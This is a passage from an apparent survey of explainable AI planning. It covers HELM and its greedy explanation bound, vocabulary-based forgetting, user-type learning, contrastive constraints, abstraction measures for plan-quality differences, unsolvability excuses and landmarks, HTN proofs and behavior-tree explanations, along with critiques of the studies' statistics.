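One can also translate any set cover problem into an explanation problem. Each set becomes a false fact, and each item becomes a foil with one action, whose preconditions are the facts for the sets that contain the item. A smallest explanation then gives a smallest cover. Sreedharan and colleagues use a reduction of this kind to prove that deciding whether an explanation with $k$ facts exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed explanation quickly by simulating the foils, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

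HELM therefore includes a faster greedy algorithm. In each round, it picks the fact with the lowest cost per foil that is still standing. If $C_p$ is the cost of fact $p$, $R(p)$ the set of foils it refutes and $F'$ the set of foils that remain, the algorithm picks the fact with the smallest value of

$$\frac{C_p}{|F' \cap R(p)|}$$

The following example has four foils and three facts:

| Fact | Cost | Foils it refutes | Cost per foil, round 1 | Cost per foil, round 2 |
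|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | already chosen |
| C | 5 | 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The algorithm picks B and then C, for a total cost of 7. Fact A alone would have cost 6.

The 2018 paper states that the greedy explanation's cost is at most $\ln k$ times the minimum cost, where $k$ is the largest number of foils that any one fact refutes. This bound can't be right, because if each fact refutes only one foil, then $k = 1$ and $\ln k = 0$, so the greedy explanation would always have zero cost. For $k = 2$, the factor is about 0.69, which would put the greedy explanation's cost below the minimum.

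The standard bound for this algorithm uses the harmonic number instead:

$$H_k = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}$$

This follows from dividing the cost of each fact the algorithm picks equally among the foils it newly refutes. Suppose a fact in the lowest-cost explanation has cost $c$ and refutes $k$ foils. While $j$ of those foils remain, the algorithm could still pick this fact at a cost of $c/j$ per foil, so the next of them to be refuted gets a share of at most $c/j$. The shares of all $k$ foils add up to at most $c \cdot H_k$.

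The two bounds also differ for larger $k$. Suppose one fact refutes all four foils at a cost of 13, while four other facts refute one foil each at costs of 3, 4, 6 and 12. In every round, one of the single-foil facts has a slightly lower cost per foil, so the algorithm selects all four, for a total cost of 25. The printed bound is only about 18, while the harmonic bound is about 27. The 2021 version repeats the $\ln k$ bound. The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm itself, only the guarantee on how far its explanation can be from the minimum cost.

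### Benchmark results

Sreedharan and colleagues tested HELM on five types of problem from the International Planning Competition, with 30 problems of each type. For each problem, they put a random half of the predicates on the list of what a user might lack. They produced the foils by picking random models from the lattice and finding plans that work there but not in the full model. The table gives the average results for four foils:

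| Problem type | Cost of telling everything on the list | Cheapest explanation | Greedy explanation | Time for cheapest | Time for greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 90.7 | 17.19 | 18.45 | 24.99 s | 10.34 s |
| Rover | 192.83 | 10.87 | 11.42 | 203.83 s | 49.32 s |
| Satellite | 62.73 | 43.27 | 43.88 | 18.67 s | 5.85 s |
| Woodworking | 154 | 28.62 | 30.41 | 24.70 s | 12.13 s |
| Sokoban | 220.69 | 136.41 | 141.93 | 8.75 s | 5.23 s |

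The greedy explanations were between 1 and 7% worse than the optimal ones, a much smaller gap than the worst case allows. With a single foil, one predicate was always enough, as the theory predicts. In these single-foil tests, the greedy algorithm was slightly faster than the optimal search in Satellite and Sokoban but slower in the other three types of problem, most of all in Rover (19.18 seconds against 7.86). It first has to work out which foils each fact refutes, which is slow when plans are long.

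How much the robot can spare the user depends on the problem. In the rover problems, the least demanding explanation is about 6% as demanding as telling the user everything on the list, but in Sokoban the figure is 62%. The Sokoban lists had only three predicates, so the robot had little to leave out.

These results concern computation. They don't test HELM's main assumption, that the user's model is in the lattice, because the researchers produced the foils by giving each artificial user a model from the lattice.

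### Costlier plans and mistaken users

The 2021 version also covers foils that work but cost more than the robot's plan. The robot states the cost of its plan, and the explanation has to show that each foil either fails or costs more. Restoring a fact never lowers a foil's cost in the user's model, so the robot can still start from the most abstract candidates.

In this setting, however, it may take several facts together to show the user that the robot's plan is better. Suppose the robot's plan takes 26 minutes and the user suggests one that she thinks takes 21. Her route has a crowded corridor and a slow door, each of which adds 3 minutes. Learning one of these facts raises her estimate only to 24 minutes, but learning both raises it to 27. The greedy algorithm evaluates each fact separately, so the researchers return to the slower search. In a version of BlocksWorld that heavily penalizes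 stacking a block on an unsteady one, this search correctly identified "unsteady" as the predicate to explain.

Another extension deals with users who are wrong about the task, such as the user who thinks somebody docked the delivery robot overnight. Her model includes "battery charged" but gives it the wrong value, so her model isn't in the lattice. The robot instead starts from a model with no facts and finds the facts that refute the foil when added. It then tells her whether each of these facts is true now, which actions need it and which actions change it. Once she has these facts right, her foil fails regardless of what else she believes.

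The robot can therefore correct the mistake that matters without knowing what the mistake is. But the explanation is longer than necessary, because this user already knows what the battery is for and model reconciliation could have changed only the one false value. The guarantee also holds only if the robot's model includes every fact she has in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that when a user's beliefs may be wrong, foils no longer accurately identify the user's level of understanding.

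### What the question reveals about the user

Even when the user has no wrong beliefs, a foil reveals much less about her expertise than the rover example suggests. It can show that she is missing something, but it can't confirm what she knows. The engineer's foil also works in the model with neither fact, where recharging from the solar cells is pointless but harmless, so someone who has never thought about the battery could suggest the same plan. If the lattice has a single top model, the search starts there for every user. The rover gives the two observers different answers because their plans have different flaws, not because it has identified one of them as an engineer.

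In the example that motivates HELM, a mission operator hears about undelivered samples and an engineer about motor recalibration. But if both ask why the rover didn't go directly to the sandstorm, HELM finds the same minimum-cost explanation for both. It would need other evidence to tell the two users apart, and Sreedharan and colleagues mention previous interactions as one possible source.

HELM also depends on the designer's list of facts. If the list omits the solar panels, every model in the lattice includes them. The engineer's foil then fails in every model, so the rover has no candidate to start from. Listing every fact in the robot's model would be safer. It shouldn't lengthen the explanations, as long as users notice when a fact they already know refutes their suggestion.

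The Sokoban experiment in the 2021 paper compared more and less detailed explanations. The amount of detail didn't depend on what a participant knew beforehand, so the experiment doesn't test whether HELM can estimate expertise.

The 2018 preprint describes a case in which the question does reveal more. Sreedharan and colleagues had a Fetch robot put away groceries, including a jar of sugar that belonged on a high shelf. The robot couldn't find a grasp that would also let it place the jar on the shelf, so its plan left that step to a person. A novice asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself, while an expert suggests a particular grasp. The answer to the novice uses the general term "reachable". The answer to the expert explains that gripping the lower part of the jar would make the robot collide with the table, and the robot can also show the expert the collision in a simulation.

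The most detailed model in this demonstration contains exact arm positions and paths. Simpler models replace the positions with regions of the object (bottom, middle or top), and eventually combine position and path into "reachable". At that level, picking something up no longer specifies a grasp, so the expert's suggestion can't be expressed. She must therefore be thinking in more detail. But the researchers wrote both questions themselves, and a designer had to work out the levels by hand.

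In the 2021 version, a designer can make the robot favor simple concepts by ordering the facts in the lattice. The search then penalizes technical facts, such as the position of a grasp, so that it tries everyday ones first. This would help a novice, but someone who wants the technical explanation would have to ask a question that only a technical fact can answer.

### Starting from the words the user knows

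A robot could start from a user's vocabulary if her words reveal more about her expertise than the flaws in her plan do. *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) assumes that the robot has a list of the task-specific terms she knows, plus any of her beliefs it is sure about. Vasileiou and Yeoh argue that an expert will probably know more of these terms than a novice. Unlike a lattice of simplified models, the list can represent a user who knows a term but doesn't understand its role in the task.

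Their method, which works on logical formulas, removes unfamiliar terms from an explanation by an operation called forgetting. One can translate their example into a story about the delivery robot, which wants to explain why it has to recharge:

1. The robot has to lift a parcel.
2. Nobody docked the robot overnight.
3. If nobody docked it overnight, its battery is low.
4. If it has to lift a parcel and its battery is low, it has to recharge.

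Suppose the user knows about lifting and docking but not about the battery. Forgetting "battery is low" merges statements 3 and 4 into "if the robot has to lift a parcel and nobody docked it overnight, it has to recharge". The conclusion still follows, from three statements instead of four.

State abstraction deletes "battery charged" from the planning model along with the reason for recharging, so HELM has to put it back. Forgetting instead keeps every conclusion that can be stated without the forgotten term. HELM therefore adds detail until the foil fails, while Vasileiou and Yeoh start with a complete explanation and remove detail.

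Removing every unfamiliar term from an explanation could make it circular, as in "the robot has to recharge because it has to recharge". To avoid this, the user sets a maximum length. The program takes an explanation from an existing model reconciliation algorithm and tries forgetting different combinations of unfamiliar terms. It stops when the explanation is short enough, even if it still contains words the user doesn't know. In one BlocksWorld problem, the shortest ordinary explanation had 59 statements. Forgetting reduced it to 46 under a loose limit and 22 under a strict one. Each run took about 37 seconds, mostly to find the original explanation.

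Vasileiou and Yeoh tested the idea online with 120 people. Participants read a robot's explanation in which random Greek letters replaced some of the terms. They had already learned the meanings of one, two or three letters. In each condition, 20 people received an explanation that used only the letters they knew, and 20 received the original explanation. All participants then rated seven statements on a five-point scale.

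When participants knew one or two letters, they rated the personalized explanations significantly higher on all seven statements. For example, participants who knew two letters rated their ability to explain the robot's behavior to someone else at 4.05 with the personalized version and 2.30 with the original. Among participants who knew three letters, those ratings were 3.35 and 2.75, which did not differ significantly, and only three of the seven statements had significantly different ratings. Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest that personalization may matter less as vocabulary grows.

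Unsurprisingly, people prefer explanations without meaningless symbols. The study measured how well participants thought they understood the robot but didn't test whether they could predict what it would do. The researchers had also taught participants the vocabulary, so the robot didn't have to estimate which terms they knew.

### Learning what kind of user is asking

A robot can learn from data how its users differ, instead of assuming that they differ in how much they know. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a rescue robot with five types of supervisor, each wrong about different things. One type thinks that refueling is unnecessary and that a puddle could break the robot. Another doesn't see why the robot picks up a first-aid kit. No type is simply more expert than the rest, so a scale from novice to engineer would be of little use.

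To find user types, researchers ask people whether a step in the robot's behavior would make sense to them if they received messages containing certain facts. From each person's answers, a program estimates the smallest set of messages that would make every step understandable to that person. It groups people who need similar messages and counts how often members of the same group disagree about the same step after receiving the same messages. Adding groups reduces these disagreements, and the program stops adding them when the reduction levels off.

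When a new user's type is unknown, the robot shows her its behavior one step at a time and asks which steps make sense. Her answers make some types more likely than others. Before each new step, the robot weighs the drawback of sending another message against the drawback of leaving her puzzled. Soni and colleagues treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard form of planning problem in which part of the situation, here the user's type, is hidden. This method gives the robot more evidence than a single foil would, but it requires data from earlier users and many answers from the new one.

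Conversation could help the explainer choose the level of detail. In *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, Luo, Studer and Dastani propose that the explainer learn about the user's background this way. The robot can also ask what she wants to hear, which may have little to do with her expertise. In *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020) build explanations of a robot's route from the user's stated preferences. *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (2024) also starts from differences in users' preferences and proposes that the robot plan its explanations under uncertainty.

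Language models make it easy to vary the wording for different audiences. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a system called COMPASS gives a language model the planner's results and a description of the user. The user may be an AI expert who understands optimization and probability, a specialist in finance or administration who cares about costs and risks, or a non-expert who needs analogies and simple terms. The system also uses an estimate of the user's state of mind. This profile can guide the vocabulary and emphasis of an explanation, but it doesn't identify which fact the user is missing.

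## Finding the detail that makes a plan worse or impossible

A user can know all the rules of a task and still not see which of them makes her suggestion worse than the planner's plan. To find out, the planner can first compute the best plan that follows her suggestion. It then removes one detail from the problem, plans again, and checks whether her suggestion is now as good as its own plan. If so, that detail is a cause of the difference.

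### Turning a question into a constraint

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them, 157 of them why-questions. Of the 168, 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms. The most common form was "why is this action in the plan, rather than not?", with 75 questions. Participants asked why an action was missing only 17 times.

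Each form of question translates into a constraint. "Why does the robot recharge?" becomes a rule that the plan must not include recharging. The researchers add this rule to the planning model, so the same planner can solve the new problem. The user sees the new plan next to the original and can add more constraints. Every plan that obeys the constraint also solves the original problem, so the planner never shows the user a plan that is invalid in the original model.

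Krarup and colleagues tested this with 840 randomly generated constraints. The median extra planning time was under 4 seconds for every test problem, but in 86 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit. Some constraints led to better plans than the original, because the planner doesn't always find the optimal plan. In those cases, the best response to the user's question is to adopt their suggestion.

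The researchers also asked 20 volunteers to use the system to understand a warehouse plan. Ten saw the differences between the plans highlighted, along with the costs, and the other ten saw the two plans without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a comparison of 20 people with this test result. The researchers must have counted each person's several ratings as independent, which overstates the evidence.

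Some users who had highlighting still wanted more than a comparison. One expected a good explanation to cover "the rules for the plan", and another wanted "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". For example, someone who wants the delivery robot to drive to the storeroom first would see from the comparison that this takes four minutes longer, but she would have to work out where the extra time comes from.

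### Removing details until the difference disappears

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, use abstraction to find why one plan is worse than another. They count a change to the model as an abstraction if every plan that was valid before remains valid. An abstraction can remove a fact throughout the model, as HELM does, or only where it is a precondition. It can also let an action take any amount of time, or let the planner choose when a fixed-time event happens, such as meat spoiling after 22 minutes. The researchers exclude the answer "because of your constraint", which is true but unhelpful.

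In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues define two measures of how well an abstraction explains a difference. Let $\pi$ be the planner's plan, $\pi^c$ the plan that obeys the user's constraint, and $M$ the cost of a plan. After abstraction $\alpha$, the planner solves both problems again and gets $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi^c_\alpha$. If $D$ is the difference in cost between two plans, then

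$$\text{convergence} = 1 - \frac{D(\pi_\alpha, \pi^c_\alpha)}{D(\pi, \pi^c)} \qquad \text{perturbation} = \frac{D(\pi, \pi_\alpha)}{M(\pi)}$$

A convergence of 1 means the difference has disappeared, and a perturbation of 0 means the cost of the planner's own plan hasn't changed.

In their example, a user asks why the planner chose Truck 1 and not Truck 2. The reason is a weight limit on a bridge. The following times are invented. Loading either truck takes 10 minutes. Truck 1 then drives across the bridge to the customer in 20 minutes, for a total of 30. Truck 2 is too heavy for the bridge, so it takes a 40-minute detour, including a 5-minute wait at a railway crossing, for a total of 50.

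| Detail removed | Planner's plan | Plan with Truck 2 | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 50 min | 0 | 0 |
| Weight limit on the bridge | 30 min | 30 min | 1 | 0 |
| All travel time | 10 min | 10 min | 1 | 0.67 |
| Wait at the railway crossing | 30 min | 45 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| Loading time | 20 min | 40 min | 0 | 0.33 |

The weight limit is the best explanation on both measures. Removing all travel time also closes the gap, but it changes the problem so much that the planner's own plan shrinks to a third of its length.

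Abstraction can widen the gap, although Krarup and colleagues claim that it never does, which would keep convergence between 0 and 1. If crossing the bridge is a separate action and the planner removes only its duration, Truck 1 needs 10 minutes and Truck 2 still needs 50. The gap grows from 20 minutes to 40, so convergence is −1.

Convergence is also hard to interpret when the constraint makes the problem unsolvable. The original gap is then defined as $M(\pi) + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a large number that exceeds the cost of any plausible plan. Suppose the detour is closed, so Truck 2 can't deliver, and $\gamma$ is 1,000. Reopening the detour gives a 50-minute plan and a convergence of $1 - 20/1030$, or about 0.98. Almost anything that makes delivery possible scores close to 1, even if Truck 2 is still much slower.

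Perturbation has a more serious problem when a user asks why a costly action is in the plan at all, which was the most common type of question in 2021. Removing the reason for the action usually removes the action too. For example, the natural answer to why the delivery robot recharges is that its arm needs a charged battery. If the planner removes this precondition, the robot can drive straight to the storeroom and pick up the parcel, with or without a rule against recharging. Convergence is 1, but the planner's own plan goes from 26 minutes to 4, so perturbation is 0.85. Perturbation works better for the trucks because the weight limit only affects the user's alternative.

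### How people explain the difference

Krarup and colleagues also studied whether people use abstractions like these when they explain plans themselves. They recruited 20 English speakers online and gave each four planning tasks with two questions per task, which produced 160 explanations. Participants saw the optimal plan and explained why an added constraint made the plan worse or, for three of the eight questions, made the task unsolvable.

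In one task, a driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. Participants explained why an unrefrigerated truck takes longer than a refrigerated one. The refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first and drive for 25 minutes in total, while the other has to take the meat to the butcher first and drive for 35.

Two coders identified the reasons in each explanation and matched them with parts of the formal planning problem. The researchers then removed each part to see what happened to the plans. At least one reason matched an abstraction in 151 of the 160 explanations (94%). The coders found 265 abstractions altogether, 53 of them distinct:

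| Effect of the abstraction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the whole difference and leaves the planner's plan equally costly | 127 | 48% |
| Removes the whole difference but makes the planner's plan cheaper | 32 | 12% |
| Removes part of the difference | 58 | 22% |
| Removes none of it | 48 | 18% |

Sixty percent of the abstractions removed the whole difference, and four in five of those had no perturbation. The second result may not hold for other questions, because all eight in the study were about using one thing instead of another, such as a different truck, instrument or path. None were about why an action was in the plan at all, and a good reason for that often has high perturbation.

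The coders classified 123 explanations as causal and 37 as descriptive. The descriptive explanations described how the plans differed but not why. One was that the plan has more steps because it uses two instruments. The coders agreed fairly well on this distinction (Cohen's kappa was 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The data also didn't support the researchers' expectation that each explanation would contain a single abstraction. Of the 151 explanations with any abstraction, 71 had one (p = 0.26), 43 had two, 30 had three and 7 had more. (These counts imply 276 abstractions, slightly more than the 265 reported.) Three quarters of these 151 had one or two, which fits Miller's finding that people expect one or two causes.

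The coding scheme probably explains much of the 94% figure. The coders counted preconditions, durations, deadlines, numerical limits, the order of actions and, in one case, even the constraint from the question as things a planner could abstract away. It would be hard to explain a plan without mentioning any of these. The coders also counted descriptive answers. When one participant wrote that the rover had to drive three times on one path and only twice on the other, they recorded this as an abstraction of driving time. The 48 abstractions that had no effect on the difference also counted towards the 94%.

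Krarup and colleagues argue that participants did more than compare the two plans. They note that 80.7% of the information in participants' explanations came from other sources, and that participants explained unsolvable tasks in much the same way, even though those tasks had no second plan. This is good evidence that participants reasoned about the task. But participants could have cited a weight limit while thinking about the full problem, without imagining a simpler one without the limit.

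The 60% figure is more informative because it shows how often people chose a detail that accounted for the whole difference. It should be compared with how often a randomly chosen detail would do the same, not with 50%, as the researchers did. That rate varies widely between problems. In the 2024 experiments, the program tried 585 combinations of abstractions on a delivery problem, and 489 of them made the plans' costs roughly equal. On an unsolvable rover problem, only 10 of 350 did.

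Participants also made mistakes that an explanation system should not copy. When the satellite had to use a second instrument, they often blamed the delay on switching the instrument on and calibrating it. The satellite could do this in parallel with other actions, so it didn't cause the delay. Nobody in the study received an explanation, so the results can't show which explanations help a listener understand a plan or predict what the machine will do.

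### Searching for a suitable detail

A program that looks for causes often finds too many. On the 2024 delivery problem, which also involves a refrigerated and an unrefrigerated truck, the first of the best-ranked abstractions removed the information about whether the meat is in a truck. The refrigerated truck could then keep the meat cold from the depot while the other truck delivered it. This closes the gap without changing the cost of the planner's plan, so it scores perfectly on both measures. But the resulting explanation is that the unrefrigerated truck is slower because the meat has to be in a truck. Removing the deadline for spoiling scores equally well, and a person would be much more likely to mention that deadline.

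In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues use the results of their study to improve the search. The program ignores the order in which it removes details. Once it finds a set of details that explains the difference, it skips every larger set containing them. It also stops removing details once the plan cost of the user's alternative is no higher than that of the planner's original plan, because further removals can only lower the plan costs and so increase perturbation.

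The researchers then compared three rules for choosing which abstraction to try next: the one that leaves the smallest difference between the two plans, the one that changes the cost of the planner's plan least, or the one that changes that plan's actions least. The third rule was the fastest, taking 218 seconds on average to find a first abstraction that removed the whole difference. A breadth-first search with the same shortcuts took 323 seconds. Most of this time goes into repeatedly solving planning problems, which limits how much a better search order can help.

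Several minutes is a long time to wait for an explanation in a conversation, but the 2024 paper suggests that it may be acceptable to teams who spend hours planning a day of rover or satellite operations. However, one rover explanation in its experiments took almost three hours.

In the follow-up, Krarup and colleagues cite their study as evidence that people tend to use few abstractions, although that hypothesis had no statistical support. The argument from perturbation is a better reason to prefer small sets of abstractions. The researchers acknowledge that people may not find human-like explanations satisfactory, and plan to test this. The constraints in their experiments were random, and often made a problem unsolvable in ways that a real user's question might not.

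### When no plan exists

Sometimes the task is impossible even without a constraint from the user. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) proposes that the planner then look for an excuse, meaning a change to the problem that would make it solvable. The method looks for changes to the initial state, whereas the abstractions above mostly relax the rules. If the storeroom is locked and the delivery robot has no key, one excuse is "I could fetch the parcel if the door were unlocked." The excuse may also alert an engineer to an error in the model, for example if the door is actually open.

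An excuse such as "I could do it if the parcel were already on board" isn't useful, because it would be true whatever the obstacle was and so doesn't explain what the obstacle is. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, add that in complex tasks an excuse may not be enough for the user to understand why the problem was unsolvable. Other researchers have produced formal proofs that no plan exists, but these are meant for computers to check.

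Sreedharan and colleagues instead tell the user which necessary step the machine can't achieve. Suppose the delivery robot has to bring the parcel to the lobby, but its dock is away for repair, so it can't recharge. The explanation takes three steps:

1. **Find the simplest model in which the task is impossible.** The program searches the model lattice as HELM does, but restores facts until no plan works at all, not just until a foil fails. Here it only has to restore "battery charged".
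2. **List the necessary subgoals.** An impossible task has no plans from which to extract subgoals, so the program goes back to a slightly simpler model in which the task is still possible. There, every plan has to get the robot to the storeroom, get the parcel on board and bring it to the lobby. Planning researchers call such subgoals landmarks.
3. **Find the first subgoal that fails in the more detailed model.** The robot can reach the storeroom but can't pick up the parcel.

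The user learns that the robot can't get the parcel on board because lifting requires a charged battery and the battery is low.

The second step works because adding detail only removes plans, so the subgoals from the simpler model are still necessary in the detailed one. In the third step, the program has to check each subgoal together with the earlier ones, in order. A rover might have enough energy to reach either of two sites but not both, and testing each site separately would miss this.

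In the researchers' example, a user asks why a single taxi can't pick up her and three friends. New city rules limit a taxi to two passengers, so the first subgoal the taxi can't achieve is holding three passengers. Some subgoals are complicated formulas that would mean little to a user. For these, *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, suggests showing a sample plan from the simpler model and pointing out where the plan fails.

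The same method can answer a question about a solvable task when the user's suggestion would make the task unsolvable. The program adds the suggestion as a constraint, as Krarup and colleagues do, and looks for the first subgoal that can no longer be reached. If a user forbade the delivery robot to recharge, she would get almost the same explanation as if its dock were away for repair.

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) applies a similar idea to systems with continuously changing quantities. Sarwar and Ray look for waypoints, regions that every successful run would have to pass through. They treat this search as a longest common subsequence problem, which means finding the longest series of items that several sequences share in the same order. They then check which waypoints the system can reach.

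All these methods need to distinguish between a plan that doesn't exist and one the planner hasn't found. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* points out that a planner's failure to find a plan for a hybrid system doesn't prove that none exists, because planning for these systems is undecidable. The thesis therefore uses a separate analysis to prove that there is no plan within a fixed bound. Simpler systems can have the same problem in practice. In the 2021 experiments, none of the 86 constrained problems that the planner failed to solve was provably unsolvable. A user who is told "that's impossible" after a three-minute search might give up on a suggestion that would have worked.

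## Explaining a plan through its hierarchy of tasks

Some planners build a plan by breaking a large task into smaller ones, so the finished plan has several levels of description. When a user asks about a step, the planner can name the larger task it belongs to, without removing facts from the model or planning again. This answer may not help the user if an engineer chose the tasks mainly to speed up the search.

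### Tasks, methods and the decomposition tree

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from a task to carry out, such as "get the parcel", whereas classical planning starts from facts to make true. A primitive task is an action the robot can execute directly. An abstract task is one the planner must first break down, using a recipe called a method.

*Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues, 2026) represents a method as a pair $(c, tn)$, where $c$ is an abstract task and $tn$ is the task network that replaces it. A task network $(T, \prec, \alpha)$ consists of a set of tasks $T$, constraints $\prec$ on their order, and a function $\alpha$ that gives each task its name. Two tasks can share a name, for instance when a robot recharges twice. The planner keeps replacing abstract tasks until only actions are left. The result is a solution if the robot can execute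 the actions in any order the constraints allow and still achieve the goal. The decomposition tree records which task each action came from.

Three methods would be enough for the delivery robot, and they produce this tree:

- Get the parcel
  - Get ready
    - Drive to the dock
    - Recharge
  - Fetch the parcel
    - Drive to the storeroom
    - Pick up the parcel

The robot can explain recharging upward, by naming the task it is part of ("I'm recharging to get ready"), or sideways, by naming a later step that depends on its effect ("I can't pick up the parcel without a charged battery"). It can explain "get ready" downward, by listing the steps ("I drive to the dock and recharge"). The user learns why she can't have her parcel in four minutes only from the sideways explanation. The upward one is enough for somebody who already knows what getting ready involves.

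The methods also limit which plans the planner can find. With these three methods, it would never produce the 30-minute plan that visits the storeroom first. If a user suggests that plan, "no method allows it" is a true answer, but she learns only about the engineer's choices.

### Explanations as proofs

*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) uses hybrid planning, which adds causal links to task hierarchies. A causal link records that one step makes a fact true for a later step that needs it. In hybrid planning, abstract tasks have preconditions and effects too, and the planner can insert tasks that no method introduced.

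Their system explains a step by proving that it is necessary. It uses four rules, under which a step is necessary if:

1. it makes part of the goal true,
2. it makes a precondition true for another necessary step,
3. it is one of the tasks in the original problem, or
4. it comes from breaking down a necessary task.

For "drive to the dock", rules 1 and 2 give a causal proof. Driving there lets the robot recharge, recharging gives it the power to pick up the parcel, and picking up the parcel achieves the goal. Rules 3 and 4 give a proof from the hierarchy. Driving to the dock is part of getting ready, which is part of getting the parcel, which is what somebody asked the robot to do.

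The system can also combine the two, because abstract tasks inherit causal links from the steps inside them. Recharging provides the battery power needed to pick up the parcel, so "get ready" provides the power needed for "fetch the parcel". Driving to the dock and recharging are both part of "get ready", so the link between them disappears at this level. The robot could then say that driving to the dock is part of getting ready, which provides the battery power needed to fetch the parcel.

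Grouping steps isn't always enough to produce a sensible explanation. In Seegebarth and colleagues' main example, a plan for sending a photo by email makes it true that the picture is attached and that the email is sent, but neither fact is the reason anyone sends a photo. An engineer can therefore define a more general fact, "picture transferred", which is true if the user has attached the picture and sent the email, printed the picture and sent a fax, or attached the picture and sent a multimedia message. The system can then explain that the user has to send the picture because her goal is to transfer it. The researchers call this reason plausible, "albeit trivial".

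The same system explains why one step comes before another. Often the later step needs something that the earlier one provides. In other cases, the order keeps one step from undoing a fact that another step needs. If the delivery robot also had to bring the parcel back to the lobby, it would have to pick up the parcel before driving away, because the pickup requires "robot in storeroom" to be true and driving away makes it false.

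Questions about order are harder to answer for abstract tasks because the tasks can overlap. In another phone example, the user opens the photo album, finds no suitable picture, takes one with the camera and then selects it. Opening the album and selecting the picture both belong to "display picture", so that task starts before "obtain picture" and ends after it. The system reasons about the start and end of each task separately, so it does not claim that the user obtained the picture first and displayed it afterwards.

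### Too many proofs

Seegebarth and colleagues tested a prototype on a plan with 26 actions and 21 abstract tasks. The program had two seconds to find as many explanations as it could for each of the 47 steps. It found between 1 and 8,147 per step, with an average of 961. For 37 steps, it finished the search in that time. An explanation is therefore easy to find, but the researchers did not settle which one to give the user.

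The delivery robot example shows why the choice matters. The robot's drive to the storeroom starts at the dock, so the robot has to be there first. Rule 2 then implies that the robot drove to the dock in order to drive from there to the storeroom. This proof is correct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the robot went to the dock at all.

Seegebarth and colleagues suggest choosing an explanation by its length, how well the user knows its tasks, and how important those tasks are. Someone who has taken many pictures on her phone only needs to hear "obtain a picture", without details of the camera mode and buttons. The system could also leave out parts of the argument that she can fill in herself, although the explanation would then no longer be a complete proof.

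"Necessary" also means only that the step is necessary in this plan, and a different plan might do without it. Rule 4 doesn't require the step to achieve anything. Suppose somebody docked the delivery robot overnight, so its battery is full, but the only method for "get ready" includes recharging. The robot would still go to the dock, and the system would prove that the trip was necessary even though it was pointless.

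Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a tool based on this work, translates the proofs into English or German. It answers two questions: why the user has to execute an action, and why she has to execute it before another. Neither question contains a foil, so the tool doesn't have to show that a plan of her own would be worse.

### The home-theater assistant

Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (2014), built these explanations into an assistant for connecting a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. The assistant gives the user one instruction at a time and changes the plan if, for example, a cable turns out to be broken. In its planning model, plugging a cable into the Blu-ray player gives the cable the player's video signal, and each further connection passes the signal on. If the user asks why she needs the first cable, the assistant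 can explain by following the causal links from that cable to the television.

The researchers tested the explanations with 59 people. They replaced the live system with a slide show so that everyone received the same instructions. Thirty participants also received two explanations at fixed points, and the other 29 received none. The longer explanation described the video signal's path from the player through an adapter and the amplifier to the television.

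Participants then rated how certain they were that their setup would work, on a five-point scale. Bercher and colleagues had expected the explanations to increase certainty, but the average was 4.50 with explanations and 4.66 without. Overall ratings of the assistant were also lower with explanations, at 25.8 out of 30 compared with 27.4 without them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

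The comparison group already averaged 4.66, so the explanations could have raised the average by at most 0.34 points. Certainty was also a poor measure of understanding, since some participants were certain despite forgetting to connect some of the cables. The researchers suggest that unrequested explanations may have annoyed people or made them suspect a trick. They still conclude from participants' comments that explanation is a beneficial feature, although neither rating supports this.

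The trial provides little evidence about hierarchy, because the longer explanation named the overall goal and the individual connections but no tasks in between, and the comparison condition had no explanation.

### Answering questions from a running behavior tree

A plan fixes the robot's actions before it moves, whereas a behavior tree selects them as the robot runs. The program regularly sends a signal, called a tick, down the tree from its root. Each node that receives the tick reports success, failure or that it is still running. Four kinds of node do most of the work:

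- A **condition** node checks whether something is true.
- An **action** node carries out a command.
- A **sequence** node runs its children from left to right and stops if one fails.
- A **fallback** node tries its children from left to right until one succeeds.

In a behavior tree for the delivery robot, "get the parcel" could be a sequence of "get ready" and "fetch the parcel". "Get ready" is a fallback. Its first child checks whether the battery is charged, and its second is a sequence called "charge up", in which the robot drives to the dock and recharges. At 23.1 volts the check fails, so the robot charges up. If somebody docked it overnight, the check succeeds and the robot goes straight to the storeroom.

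Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, programmed a Fetch robot to collect the parts of a gearbox, and wrote algorithms that answer questions from its tree. The robot knows which node is running, so it can find most answers by moving up or down from there. The delivery robot could answer as follows while it recharges, if its engineer has marked "get ready" as a subtree, a self-contained part of the tree:

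| Question | Where the robot looks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The running node | "I recharge." |
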